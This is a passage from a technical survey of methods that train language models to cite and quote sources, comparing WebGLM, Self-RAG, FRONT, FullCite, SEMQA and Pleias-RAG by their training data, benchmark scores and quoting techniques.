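To train WebGLM's generator, the team took questions from ELI5, found five references for each, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3, write answers with numbered citations, using a prompt with one worked example. This produced 83,000 answers, but some cited the wrong reference or one that did not exist. An answer's wording was usually a better guide to the right source than its citation numbers, so the team reassigned the citations by word overlap. A program split each answer into segments at the citation marks, measured how many words each segment shared with each reference (a score called ROUGE-1), and cited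 every reference that scored above a threshold.

The team also used the same measure to filter the answers. They removed those that shared few words with any reference, since text-davinci-003 had probably written them from memory. They also removed answers that cited too few references or had too many wrong citation numbers, which left about 45,000 answers.

Word overlap is a crude measure of whether a source supports an answer. "The treaty was signed in 1783" and "The treaty was not signed in 1783" share nearly all their words, so ROUGE-1 would miss a contradiction that an entailment model would detect. The filter still improved the data. On a sample of 210 examples, evaluators scored citation accuracy at 2.37 out of 3 for the unfiltered answers and 2.69 for the filtered ones. The gain was smaller when Liu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter generator on each version. Citation accuracy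 rose from 2.66 to 2.74 with the filtered data, and correctness did not change.

WebGLM also needed a substitute for the experts' comparisons, and the team built one from thumbs-up votes on question-and-answer forums. They kept questions with at least eight answers that had more than three votes each. Voters may have favoured long answers, and the first scorers trained on their votes did, so the team cut every answer to the median length for its question and dropped any that were less than half that long. They then paired answers more than five places apart in the vote ranking, because answers closer together differed too little for the scorer to learn from. This produced 249,000 comparisons, more than seven times as many as GopherCite's reward model had, without requiring any new ratings.

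The scorer, a 6-billion-parameter model, picked the forum answer with more votes in only 59.6% of pairs from the ELI5 test set, where guessing would give 50%. Using it to choose among WebGLM's candidate answers still raised the human rating for correctness from 2.76 to 2.81 and for citation accuracy from 2.72 to 2.76. The share of answers whose content the raters could find entirely in the references fell slightly, from 96.1% to 94.3%. A plausible reason is that the scorer was trained on forum votes, and forum voters have no set of references to check an answer against.

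### How WebGLM compared with WebGPT

Liu and colleagues recruited 15 people with master's-level education to rate answers to the 272 demo questions. WebGPT was not publicly available, but OpenAI had posted its answers. In a separate comparison on 200 of the questions, evaluators ranked the systems' answers alongside a human-written answer. The last column of the table shows how often they preferred each system's answer to the human one.

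| System | Correctness (0–3) | Citation accuracy (0–3) | Truthfulness (0–1) | Preferred to human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, 175 billion | 2.89 | 2.84 | 0.975 | 45% |
| WebGLM, 10 billion | 2.81 | 2.76 | 0.998 | 43% |
| Perplexity.ai | 2.32 | 2.51 | 0.975 | 21% |
| WebGPT, 13 billion | 2.10 | 2.77 | 0.872 | 18% |

The 43% became the headline result. On 200 questions, the two-point gap from the large WebGPT is well within chance, but the 25-point lead over the small WebGPT is not. WebGLM is about the same size as the small WebGPT and was trained without expert demonstrations, yet it produced much better answers.

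But the team removed the citation marks before evaluators ranked the answers, so the win rates don't measure how well the systems cite. In the ratings of citation accuracy, WebGLM and the small WebGPT are nearly tied, at 2.76 and 2.77. The small WebGPT's weakness was that its answers were often wrong. Because the two systems also differ in base model, search method and scorer, WebGLM's advantage can't be attributed to its training answers alone.

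The paper's best evidence for the view that data can replace scale comes from a cleaner test, which gave different generators the same references, collected by the large WebGPT. WebGLM's generator scored 2.88 for correctness and 2.81 for citation accuracy, and the large WebGPT scored 2.89 and 2.84. Training on 45,000 filtered machine-written answers had brought a 10-billion-parameter model to within a few hundredths of a point of a system that had 17 times as many parameters and relied on expert annotators.

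### Self-RAG's four kinds of token

WebGLM uses a separate scorer for judging, without giving it the evidence. In *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, October 2023), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM, the generator judges its own evidence as it writes. The researchers started with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and added a few special tokens, called reflection tokens, to its vocabulary. The model generates these like ordinary words, but each one records a judgement.

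| Kind of token | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether the next sentence needs a passage | yes, no, continue with the current passage |
| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the question | relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs the sentence | fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the whole response is a good reply | 1 to 5 |

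The last two closely resemble GopherCite's human ratings. Asai and colleagues cite the GopherCite paper for their definition of support, and they note that usefulness, which ignores whether the answer is true, can be seen as GopherCite's "plausible". DeepMind had collected such judgements from people and trained a separate reward model on them. In Self-RAG, the generator learns to write the judgements as part of its own text.

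To get the labels, the team gave GPT-4 an instruction, a few worked examples and a case to judge for each kind of token. After discarding badly formatted replies, they had about 12,600 labels for retrieval, 11,200 for support, 19,300 for relevance and 3,800 for usefulness. They checked 20 cases of each kind by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 95% for retrieval and relevance, 90% (18 of 20) for support and 80% for usefulness, though these rates are rough because the samples are so small.

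Labelling the whole training set with GPT-4 would have been expensive and hard for others to repeat, so Self-RAG trained a copy of Llama 2 7B, the critic, to imitate GPT-4's labels. On held-out cases the critic matched GPT-4 93.8% of the time for retrieval and 93.5% for support, but only 80.2% for relevance and 73.5% for usefulness. In most of the usefulness errors, the critic confused scores of 4 and 5, which people also disagree on.

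### Writing the judgements into the training data

The critic then went through 145,619 existing pairs of instructions and responses, which the paper rounds to 150,000. These came from general collections of chatbot instructions and from question-answering datasets. For each pair, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The critic decided whether outside information would help with the response at all. If not, it added only a usefulness score at the end.
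2. If so, a retriever searched Wikipedia using the instruction and the finished response together as the query.
3. A program split the response into sentences, and the critic decided for each sentence whether it needed a passage.
4. Where it did, the critic judged each retrieved passage for relevance and support. The program inserted a relevant passage that fully or partially supported the sentence, taking the one the retriever had ranked highest if there were several. If no passage qualified, it inserted one at random.
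5. The critic's judgements went in next to the passage and the sentence, and a usefulness score closed the response.

In one of the original pairs, the question is when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out, and the answer is "October 23, 2016". The new version of the response starts with a token calling for retrieval, followed by a Wikipedia passage about the season, marked relevant, and then the date, marked fully supported, with a usefulness score of 5. A request for a poem about a sunset keeps its original text, with tokens indicating that no retrieval is needed.

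In this data, a person or model wrote each response first, and the retriever then looked for a passage to go with it. Because of step 4, the training set also contains badly supported sentences. They are labeled as such, so the model learns what both supported and unsupported sentences look like, and the labels later help tell the two apart.

The generator trained on this text by ordinary next-token prediction, with the inserted passages excluded from the loss. Training involved no reinforcement learning, and no reward model ran alongside the generator. It took four Nvidia A100 processors, which many university departments could afford in 2023.

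### How Self-RAG writes a sentence

To answer a question, Self-RAG first estimates whether it needs a passage. It compares the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" retrieval tokens and searches if

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} > \delta.$$

Self-RAG set the threshold $\delta$ to 0.2 for most tasks. For ALCE, where every sentence needs a citation, it set $\delta$ to 0, so the model always searched.

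The model then reads each retrieved passage (five by default) separately and writes one candidate sentence from it, along with relevance, support and usefulness tokens. GopherCite also wrote each candidate from a single page, but it chose once for the whole answer. Self-RAG chooses at every sentence, so one answer can draw on several sources. At each step, its search keeps and extends the two best partial answers.

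Each candidate sentence $y_t$, written from passage $d$ in reply to question $x$, gets the score

$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + 1.0\, s_{\text{rel}} + 1.0\, s_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{use}}.$$

The first term is the model's probability for the sentence, given the question, the passage and the text so far. The other three come from the probabilities of the reflection tokens, normalised within each kind of token. The relevance score $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the probability of "relevant". The support score $s_{\text{sup}}$ is the probability of "fully" plus half the probability of "partially". The usefulness score $s_{\text{use}}$ is the average of the grades 1 to 5, counted as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and weighted by their probabilities.

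An example with invented probabilities shows how the terms interact. The question is "When did the US break away from England?" From passage A, about the Declaration of Independence, the model writes that the colonies declared independence in July 1776. From passage B, about the tax disputes before the war, it writes, in a smoother sentence, that the colonies broke away in 1775.

| | Sentence from A | Sentence from B |
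|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Relevant | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Support: fully / partially / not at all | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Usefulness: 5 / 4 / 3 / 2 | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 / 0 |

For sentence A, the support score is 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.80, and the usefulness score is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.60. For B they are 0.40 and 0.75. The totals are

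$$f_A = 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 2.30$$

$$f_B = 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 2.075$$

Self-RAG therefore keeps the sentence from A and cites passage A. Without the support term, A would total 1.50 and B 1.675, so Self-RAG would choose B. The user can change the weights without retraining the model, or set a hard rule that drops any sentence marked unsupported.

This method depends on the model grading its own output correctly, and sometimes the model gets it wrong. Asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG named Sam Harris and marked the answer as fully supported, although the passage was about a different book, his essay *Lying*. In another case, it wrote that a banker had been chief executive of Coutts since 2010 and correctly marked the sentence as contradicted, because according to the passage he stepped down in 2015. In a check of 50 sampled outputs, Asai and colleagues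 report that human annotators agreed with the support tokens 90% of the time for short factual answers and 85% of the time for biographies.

### What Self-RAG scored on ALCE

Asai and colleagues used only one of ALCE's three datasets, ASQA, which has ambiguous questions. Every system with retrieval received the same five passages per question. The scores are ALCE's own, in per cent.

| System | Correctness | Citation precision | Citation recall |
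|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 30.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 31.7 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 40.7 | 65.1 | 76.6 |
| Llama 2-chat 13B with retrieval | 32.8 | 19.8 | 36.1 |
| Alpaca 13B with retrieval | 34.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, same training pairs without passages or tokens | 31.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The model in the last row was trained on the same instructions and responses as Self-RAG 7B and received the same passages at test time, but its training text contained no passages or reflection tokens. It found slightly more of the reference answers than Self-RAG did, but its citations were almost worthless. The added passages and reflection tokens, together with the sentence-by-sentence selection they make possible, therefore account for practically all of Self-RAG's ability to cite. They did not improve correctness on ASQA, but on PopQA, a set of short questions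 about obscure people and things, they raised accuracy from 48.7% to 54.9%.

Asai and colleagues also claim that Self-RAG beats ChatGPT on citation precision, but this is true only under their own test conditions. They gave ChatGPT instructions but no worked examples. Gao and colleagues had given it two examples and, with five passages, got a precision of 72.5%, higher than either Self-RAG model, and a recall of 73.6%. Part of the difference may come from the version of ChatGPT or from the tighter length limit that Asai and colleagues used. Either way, it is fairer to describe Self-RAG as about level with the ChatGPT of 2023 than as better.

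The gap between Self-RAG and other small models is also narrower than it appears in the table. In the ALCE study, Vicuna-13B fully supported about half of its sentences on ASQA with worked examples in its prompt and no special training in citing. Alpaca and the plain Llama 2 had to write citation numbers in a format they had hardly seen before, whereas Self-RAG's software tracks which passage each sentence came from and cannot garble the number. Training still seems to have raised small models' recall from roughly 50% to roughly 70%.

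Self-RAG's citation recall and precision are nearly identical, while ChatGPT's recall is more than 11 points above its precision. This follows from how ALCE scores citations. If every sentence cites exactly one passage, a supported sentence earns a point for both recall and precision, and an unsupported sentence earns neither. Self-RAG writes each sentence from one passage, so it has little opportunity to add unnecessary citations. ChatGPT could cite up to three passages per sentence, which helps recall but can lower precision.

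The small models did worse on correctness. Self-RAG found 30 to 32% of the reference answers, while ChatGPT found about 41%. The reflection tokens did not cause this gap, since the model without them scored about the same. The base model is a more likely cause. Answering an ASQA question requires identifying its several readings and covering each one, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did this less well than ChatGPT. The evidence is therefore stronger that small models can learn to cite than that they can learn to answer as fully as a large one.

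Self-RAG stayed close to its evidence. On two sets of short factual questions, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15% to 20% for three other instruction-trained models. Those models produced the missing answers from memory, so there was no retrieved passage to cite for them.

### Was the test in the training data?

Self-RAG's 145,619 training examples included 3,897 from ASQA's own training set, or just under 3%. The test questions were different, but Self-RAG had still been trained on the task, while ChatGPT was only prompted. The ASQA scores therefore show what a small model can do on the kind of question it was trained on, but not that the skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds.

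The paper's best evidence on that point comes from PopQA and biographies, neither of which was in the training list. Human raters judged these answers by GopherCite's "supported and plausible" standard and accepted most of them, but they skipped answers that Self-RAG had marked as irrelevant or unsupported. ALCE's other two datasets would have been a harder test. On QAMPARI, for instance, a model that writes each sentence from a single passage may have trouble listing six films from six different pages.

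### Which parts mattered

To test how much each part of Self-RAG contributed, Asai and colleagues removed parts one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter version trained on 50,000 examples. They tested on PopQA, the public-health claims of PubHealth, and 150 ASQA questions. Training without retrieved passages hurt results across the tasks, as did training with the top passage always inserted and no reflection tokens. At test time, using only the top-ranked passage caused a large drop on PopQA and ASQA, and removing the support term from the score worsened ASQA results.

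These tests do not fully separate the effect of the critic's labels from the effect of choosing among passages. The version trained without a critic has no reflection tokens, so it also cannot choose between five candidate sentences. Some of the labels' apparent benefit may come from having several candidates to choose from.

Raising the weight on support increased citation precision on ASQA but lowered MAUVE, ALCE's fluency measure. Longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that no passage supports. The need for retrieval varied by task. According to the project page for *Self-RAG*, searching less often reduced accuracy by a relative 40% on PopQA but only 2% on PubHealth.

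More training data also helped. Self-RAG compared models trained on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 examples with the full model, trained on 150,000. Results on PopQA and citation precision on ASQA were still improving at 150,000, while the model without reflection tokens gained little between 50,000 and 150,000. A few annotators could have written 5,000 examples by hand, but a method that keeps improving past 50,000 gives a small group a strong reason to let a machine do the labelling.

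### The hidden teachers

The main objection to this view is that both projects used OpenAI models as teachers. A teacher model is a stronger model whose outputs train a smaller one. Text-davinci-003 wrote every answer in WebGLM's training set, and its choices of which references to cite helped train WebGLM's retriever. GPT-4 supplied all of the roughly 47,000 labels used to train Self-RAG's critic. About 65,000 of Self-RAG's training responses, or 44%, also come from GPT-4 Alpaca, Stanford Alpaca and ShareGPT, which are collections of text by OpenAI models. On this reading, the small models still depended on a laboratory's scale and paid raters, but the laboratory was OpenAI, whose own models had learned from large numbers of human ratings.

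The objection is right about where the data came from, but Self-RAG did not learn to cite simply by training on text written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The Llama 2 model trained on the same responses had a citation precision of 5%. That leaves the support labels as the source, and human annotators could also provide these, because each label only requires judging whether one passage supports one sentence.

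WebGLM's results support the same conclusion. When Liu and colleagues replaced the 10-billion-parameter student with its teacher, text-davinci-003, and kept the same retriever, citation accuracy fell from 2.72 to 2.61 and correctness stayed the same. The teacher had no worked example in that test, but it also trailed, by 2.73 to 2.81, when it was given examples and both models used WebGPT's references. A student can cite more accurately than its teacher because it never trains on the teacher's worst answers, and in this case nearly half of what text-davinci-003 wrote was discarded.

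A version of either system trained without a closed model would settle the matter. Liu and colleagues mention that an open model, GLM-130B, could have written the answers, but they used text-davinci-003. Asai and colleagues say they trained a critic because GPT-4 is expensive and its results are hard to reproduce, but the critic still learned from GPT-4 alone.

At the time, public datasets could only partly replace proprietary models. HAGRID's answers were written by GPT-3.5, and its human judgements of support are only about a sixth as numerous as the judgements GPT-4 supplied for Self-RAG. FEVER, the fact-checking dataset that DeepMind had turned into comparisons for GopherCite, is larger and was made without a language model. Self-RAG's training mix includes nearly 10,000 FEVER examples, but it uses them as ordinary tasks to complete, not as a source of support labels.

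Dependence on a teacher model also matters less once the teacher model's outputs are public. WebGLM released its data and code, and Self-RAG released its code, trained models and training data. A group that starts from those files does not need OpenAI, whereas nobody outside DeepMind could start from GopherCite's ratings.

### What later work found

*RAGLAB* (2024), a toolkit for comparing retrieval methods, used the public Self-RAG data to retrain the model on Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *RAGLAB* also trained matching models on the same data without the special tokens, for use with the competing methods, so that no method would benefit merely from better training text. The baselines in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) include versions of Self-RAG built on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The recipe can thus be applied to base models that did not exist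 when Asai and colleagues wrote it.

A later paper, *Replace, Don't Expand* (2025), uses the name "Self-RAG" for GPT-4o prompted to imitate the procedure, not for the trained model. GPT-4o grades the retrieved documents, writes an answer, and checks whether the answer is grounded in the documents and addresses the question. If either check fails, it rewrites the query and tries again, up to three times. The experiment involves no small models or training data, so its scores are not evidence about either.

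*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) tested the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG on completing facts about little-known entities, such as where a given architect studied. On a dataset called MALT, Self-RAG gave exactly the right answer 54.2% of the time. Llama 2-chat 7B scored 13.6% without any documents, and RECOMP, a method that condenses the retrieved passages first, scored 37.1%. The paper's own method scored 58.6% using Llama 2-chat 7B without extra training.

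This result is only limited evidence that a small model can do without special training, because the winning system also relied on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each relation to improve the search and summarised the retrieved passages before they were passed to the small model. Self-RAG needed a closed model only to create its training data, yet it came within five points of the winning system, which calls one for every question.

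Self-RAG's results are weaker on harder material. *Token-Guard* (2026) lists it as a baseline on seven question-answering sets that include financial reports and medical abstracts. Its scores for word overlap with the reference answer (F1) range from 32.9 to 86.7. The paper prints an average of 51.8, but the seven scores average 49.1. That is still well ahead of two methods in which a model revises its own answers, which average 38.0 and 30.9. *Token-Guard* attributes Self-RAG's sharp drops to unreliable retrieval. This fits the design, because Self-RAG takes 98% of its correct answers from the retrieved passages and has little else to rely on when they are bad.

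Both of these 2026 comparisons score answers but not citations. They suggest that Self-RAG is still a respectable small question-answering system three years on, but they do not test the result that makes it relevant here, its citation scores of around 70% on ASQA.

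## The view that a citation should be a verbatim quote

Most open systems kept GopherCite's idea of citing sources but dropped its verbatim quotes. WebGLM, Self-RAG and the systems scored on ALCE cite whole passages. On ALCE, a reader may have to search 300 words for the few that support one sentence. GopherCite showed those few words next to the answer. Menick and colleagues chose quotes because they make it quicker to judge whether a source supports the answer. They contrasted GopherCite with LaMDA, a Google chatbot of the same period that showed only a web address and left the user to find the evidence.

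Several groups have since tried to restore verbatim quotation. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, give a practical reason from their work at PleIAs, their Paris company, which had built question-answering systems for regulated industries since 2023. When an answer only pointed to a passage, checking the answer against it took too much effort in practice.

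### How much checking time a quote saves

In *SEMQA*, Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) measured the saving. In this Google task, an answer mixes spans copied word for word with short connecting phrases in free text, and each copied span carries the number of its source. Writers produced 4,009 answers to 1,376 questions for the public dataset, QuoteSum, using an interface that recorded the source of each span they copied from Wikipedia passages. Because the factual parts are copied, a program can score an answer by comparing strings, without an entailment model.

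Raters then judged answers from PaLM 2, a closed Google model, prompted with either four QuoteSum examples or four ALCE examples. They needed less than half as much time per word to judge the quoted answers. They also rated the quoted answers higher for correctness and for how helpful the sources were, but slightly lower for fluency. The quoted answers were longer, so raters saved less time per answer than per word.

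One question was who plays the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast*. The quoted answer included "Susan Egan and Terrence Mann", copied from a passage about the musical, although Egan played Belle. The ALCE-style answer named only actors who had played the Beast, but it left out Dan Stevens, who was in the quoted answer.

The two prompts differed in their examples as well as their format. Software picked QuoteSum examples that resembled each test question, while the ALCE examples were always the same four. To partly separate the effects of format and examples, Schuster and colleagues converted the QuoteSum examples to ordinary sentence citations but selected them in the same way. On an automatic measure of accuracy, the quoted answers scored 45.3, the converted ones 39.0 and the ALCE ones 34.1. Quoting therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap in accuracy. They did not repeat the timing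 study with the converted examples, so the better examples may also explain some of the time saved.

Small models can learn this format. Flan-T5 XXL, an open-weight model trained on QuoteSum, scored 78.6 on a measure that combines accurate quoting with fluency, compared with 66.2 for the best PaLM 2 version with five examples in its prompt.

### Three ways to get an exact quote

A language model asked to quote often changes a word or two. Developers can prevent this while the model writes, repair the quote afterwards, or train the model to copy more accurately.

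**Constrained decoding** prevents it. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability $p(v)$. While the model is writing a quote, a program finds the set $A$ of tokens that would continue the quote along some span of the source, adds the token that ends the quote, and rules out everything else:

$$p'(v) = \begin{cases} p(v) \,/ \sum_{u \in A} p(u) & \text{if } v \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

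GopherCite's blocking program kept quotes verbatim but let the model start a new fragment, and the handwritten examples in the prompt join separate fragments with an ellipsis. The fragments are exact, but the reader cannot see what the model left out between them.

The mask checks only the next token, so it can allow a word that prevents the model from finishing the sentence it is copying. For example, a document used in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) has a heading about "culturally responsive learning environments" and a later sentence saying that "culturally responsible learning environments" affirm students' value. If the model is copying the sentence but writes "responsive", the mask allows it because the word occurs in the heading. After "environments", however, the model must either copy the unrelated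 remark that follows the heading or end the quote.

**Matching afterwards** lets the model write freely. A program then finds the span in the source that is most like the attempted quote and puts it in the quote's place. Yeginbergen and colleagues measure likeness by Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

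In the example, the model wrote "responsive" instead of "responsible". The two versions of the sentence share 13 of 15 words, for a score of 0.87. This is above the 0.7 threshold, so the program replaces the model's quote with the source's sentence. A quote missing the word "not" could pass the threshold just as easily, but the reader would see the original wording and could notice that it contradicts the claim.

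**Training on quote-first examples** teaches the model to copy out its evidence before it answers. This makes exact quotes likely but, unlike the other two methods, doesn't guarantee them.

In an early comparison in the GopherCite paper, matching evidence to a finished answer worked better than having the model write its own quotes. Menick and colleagues tested the original Gopher on their ELI5 questions, with only worked examples in its prompt. Raters found 20.7% of its answers supported and plausible when it wrote quotes under the constraint, and 42.1% when a program matched the evidence afterwards. The matching version also chose among eight samples and showed two more sentences of evidence than there were sentences in the answer, so the method of quoting probably explains only part of the gap.

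### FullCite's comparison of the methods

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared prompting, constrained decoding and matching in a framework called FullCite, published in June 2026. After every claim, the model must give a document number and a verbatim snippet. The researchers used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, without further training. The questions came from ASQA, the biomedical set BioASQ, and ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields. The table shows snippet F1, which measures how closely the quoted text overlaps with reference evidence. For ASQA and ExpertQA, GPT-5.4-mini selected that evidence and the researchers then reviewed it by hand.

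| Model and method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompt only | 12.80 | 6.18 | 5.56 |
| Qwen, matched afterwards | 61.87 | 24.23 | 28.44 |
| Qwen, constrained | 55.11 | 17.35 | 27.23 |
| Gemma, prompt only | 12.42 | 28.84 | 16.01 |
| Gemma, matched afterwards | 41.80 | 20.90 | 30.13 |
| Gemma, constrained | 29.99 | 20.76 | 27.34 |

The main result is the rise from 12.80 to 61.87. The matching and constrained versions quote much more often than the prompt-only version, because a badly formed answer triggers up to three new attempts. This is a bigger change than the repair of misquoted words, which cannot explain most of the rise. When Qwen quoted from the prompt alone, its wording was already close to the reference, scoring 87.9 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared words in the same order, against 92.7 after matching.

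If every attempt fails, the system replies that it cannot answer from the documents. On ASQA it did this for 0.2% of questions with prompting alone, 41.7% with matching and 56.6% with the constraint. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answering mainly the questions whose evidence is easy to quote.

In an even simpler baseline, Gemma wrote an answer without citations, and a retriever then attached the most similar sentence from the supplied documents. It scored 75.07 on ASQA and 32.70 on ExpertQA, more than any version of FullCite, but only 16.83 on BioASQ. Adding citations to a finished answer had worked badly in the ALCE study, but there the model answered from memory and the retriever had to choose among 100 passages. FullCite's ASQA questions come with an average of 1.6 documents, all selected because they contain the evidence. The test therefore measures how well a system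 finds the right sentence in a good document, which is only the last step of what GopherCite had to do.

### FRONT: training a model to quote first

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to copy out supporting quotes, each with its document number, and then write a cited answer. They call the method FRONT. GopherCite wrote the answer $a$ first and the evidence $e$ second. FRONT reverses the order, so for a question $q$ and retrieved text $c$:

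$$P(a, e \mid q, c) = P(e \mid q, c)\; P(a \mid e, q, c)$$

Huang and colleagues made the training data by having ChatGPT answer real search queries, using five retrieved web passages for each and citing them. They filtered out uninformative or poorly supported answers, which left nearly 8,000. ChatGPT then extracted the words in each cited passage that supported the statement citing it.

After learning from these examples, the model sometimes wrote answers that did not agree with its own quotes, so Huang and colleagues added a second stage. They built pairs of responses that open with the same quotes. One continues with the good answer $a^+$, the other with a poor answer $a^-$ from a small model without this training. The method, direct preference optimisation, increases the following margin, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting version, $x$ is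 the question with its passages, and $\beta$ is a constant:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e, a^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e, a^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e, a^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e, a^- \mid x)}$$

Each probability is the probability of the quotes times the probability of the answer given the quotes. The quotes are the same in both terms, so their probability cancels. The second stage therefore trains the model to follow its quotes but does not directly train it to copy them more accurately.

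The next table gives ALCE's citation recall and precision, in per cent. All the models except ChatGPT have 7 billion parameters.

| System | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answers without quotes | 67.7 / 63.7 | 42.3 / 40.1 | 21.4 / 21.4 |
| Trained to quote first | 70.7 / 64.5 | 47.6 / 44.8 | 22.5 / 22.6 |
| FRONT (quotes and preference stage) | 77.7 / 69.9 | 58.6 / 55.3 | 24.7 / 24.8 |
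| Self-RAG | 67.8 / 67.0 | 22.3 / 32.4 | 10.5 / 18.8 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 72.8 / 69.7 | 49.4 / 47.1 | 19.1 / 22.0 |

FRONT cites better than ChatGPT on all three datasets. Quoting first added 3 points of citation recall on ASQA and 5 on ELI5, and the preference stage added another 7 and 11. Huang and colleagues did not try the preference stage on a model that writes no quotes, so most of FRONT's advantage may not depend on quoting. FRONT's answers were also less complete than ChatGPT's on two of the datasets. On QAMPARI, for example, its recall of the correct list entries was 11.5%, compared with 20.3% for ChatGPT.

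Of the three datasets, the Self-RAG paper tested only ASQA, so the Self-RAG row adds results for the other two. Its citations are much worse on those, and its recall of the correct entries on QAMPARI was 2.3%. Self-RAG was trained on ASQA questions, and its ability to cite transferred poorly to explanations and lists.

ALCE scores the cited passages but not the quotes, so annotators checked the quotes in 50 FRONT responses from each dataset. They found that 94% of the quotes on ASQA, 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI came from the cited document. In a sample of the quotes ChatGPT wrote to train FRONT, 93% did, so FRONT learned partly from false examples. A plain string comparison could have removed most of them.

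### Pleias-RAG: quoting with very small models

The Pleias-RAG models, which Langlais and colleagues released in April 2025, are much smaller, with about 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They write each quote directly after the claim, inside a reference tag modelled on Wikipedia's footnotes. Langlais and colleagues chose to have the models generate the quotes themselves. They infer that in Anthropic's citation feature, launched in January 2025, software cuts the documents into chunks, the model outputs chunk identifiers, and the software inserts the text. That method guarantees an exact quote, but the quote can be as long as a paragraph, whereas a model that writes its own quote can shorten it to the relevant part.

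Langlais and colleagues continued the training of two existing models on 3.1 million artificial examples. For each example, a version of Google's open-weight Gemma model generated a question that a given excerpt could answer, and a keyword search found related excerpts. Gemma wrote 4,000 example answers with reasoning and quotes, which the team corrected and used to train a smaller Gemma model to write the rest. The process used no closed models, so small models can learn to write answers with quotes without training data from OpenAI's models, which neither WebGLM nor Self-RAG had shown.

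Langlais and colleagues do not report how often the Pleias models' quotes are exact, or how often they support the claim. The scores they do publish are for short answers to questions that combine facts from two or more sources. On HotPotQA, a common test of this kind, the Pleias models do about as well as models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

One of their sample answers shows why both rates matter. The question asks for the 2011 population of the village at one end of the A5117, an English road. The 350-million-parameter model first says that Helsby had 5,117 inhabitants, a figure it took from the road number. It attaches a quote about the road that doesn't mention population, and it changes the source's "It" to "The A5117". Later in the same sentence, the model gives the correct figure, 4,972, with an exact quote that supports it.

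A program can measure the first of these rates without human help by comparing two strings. GopherCite's reinforcement learning already penalised inexact quotes, and Langlais and colleagues suggest quote matching as a training signal for later versions.

### What an exact quote proves

An exact quote proves that the words are in the source, but not that they support the claim. In another Pleias sample, an Italian question asks who first recorded the song that replaced "If You've Got Trouble" in the plans for the Beatles film *Help!*. The model answers Lennon–McCartney, adding that they wrote the replacement, "Act Naturally", and that the Beatles recorded it. As evidence, it quotes word for word a source that credits Johnny Russell and Voni Morrison with writing the song and Buck Owens and the Buckaroos with first recording it. The answer is wrong, although Langlais and colleagues present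 the sample as a success at switching between languages. A reader of Italian can see the mistake at once because the quote contains the correct answer, but it would have been harder to spot if the model had given only a passage number.

A claim can be false even when a quote supports it. On TruthfulQA, raters who saw GopherCite's answers with their quotes judged 59.3% supported and plausible. Raters who saw the same answers without the quotes, but with a list of known correct and incorrect replies, judged only 22.2% truthful and informative. So at least 37% of the answers were judged supported and plausible but not truthful and informative. Besides the Red Bull reply, these included the claim that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, which came with a quote about the plot of *Fahrenheit 451*.

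Gopher without any evidence scored 21.2% on the same measure, so quoting brought practically no gain. On truthfulness alone, GopherCite did worse than Gopher, at 22.4% against 31.0%. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and GopherCite had less chance to benefit from this because it had to answer every question.

A true quote can also mislead by what it omits. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study when several others failed to reproduce its result. They suggest having a second model search for quotes against the claim. FullCite's results suggest that document order can also bias citations. On BioASQ, where each question came with five documents, 81.8% of the prompted citations went to the first two.

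Having nothing to quote hurt GopherCite on the Red Bull question, and it is a problem for other true claims too. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to support.

### Evidence that a model cites and evidence that it uses

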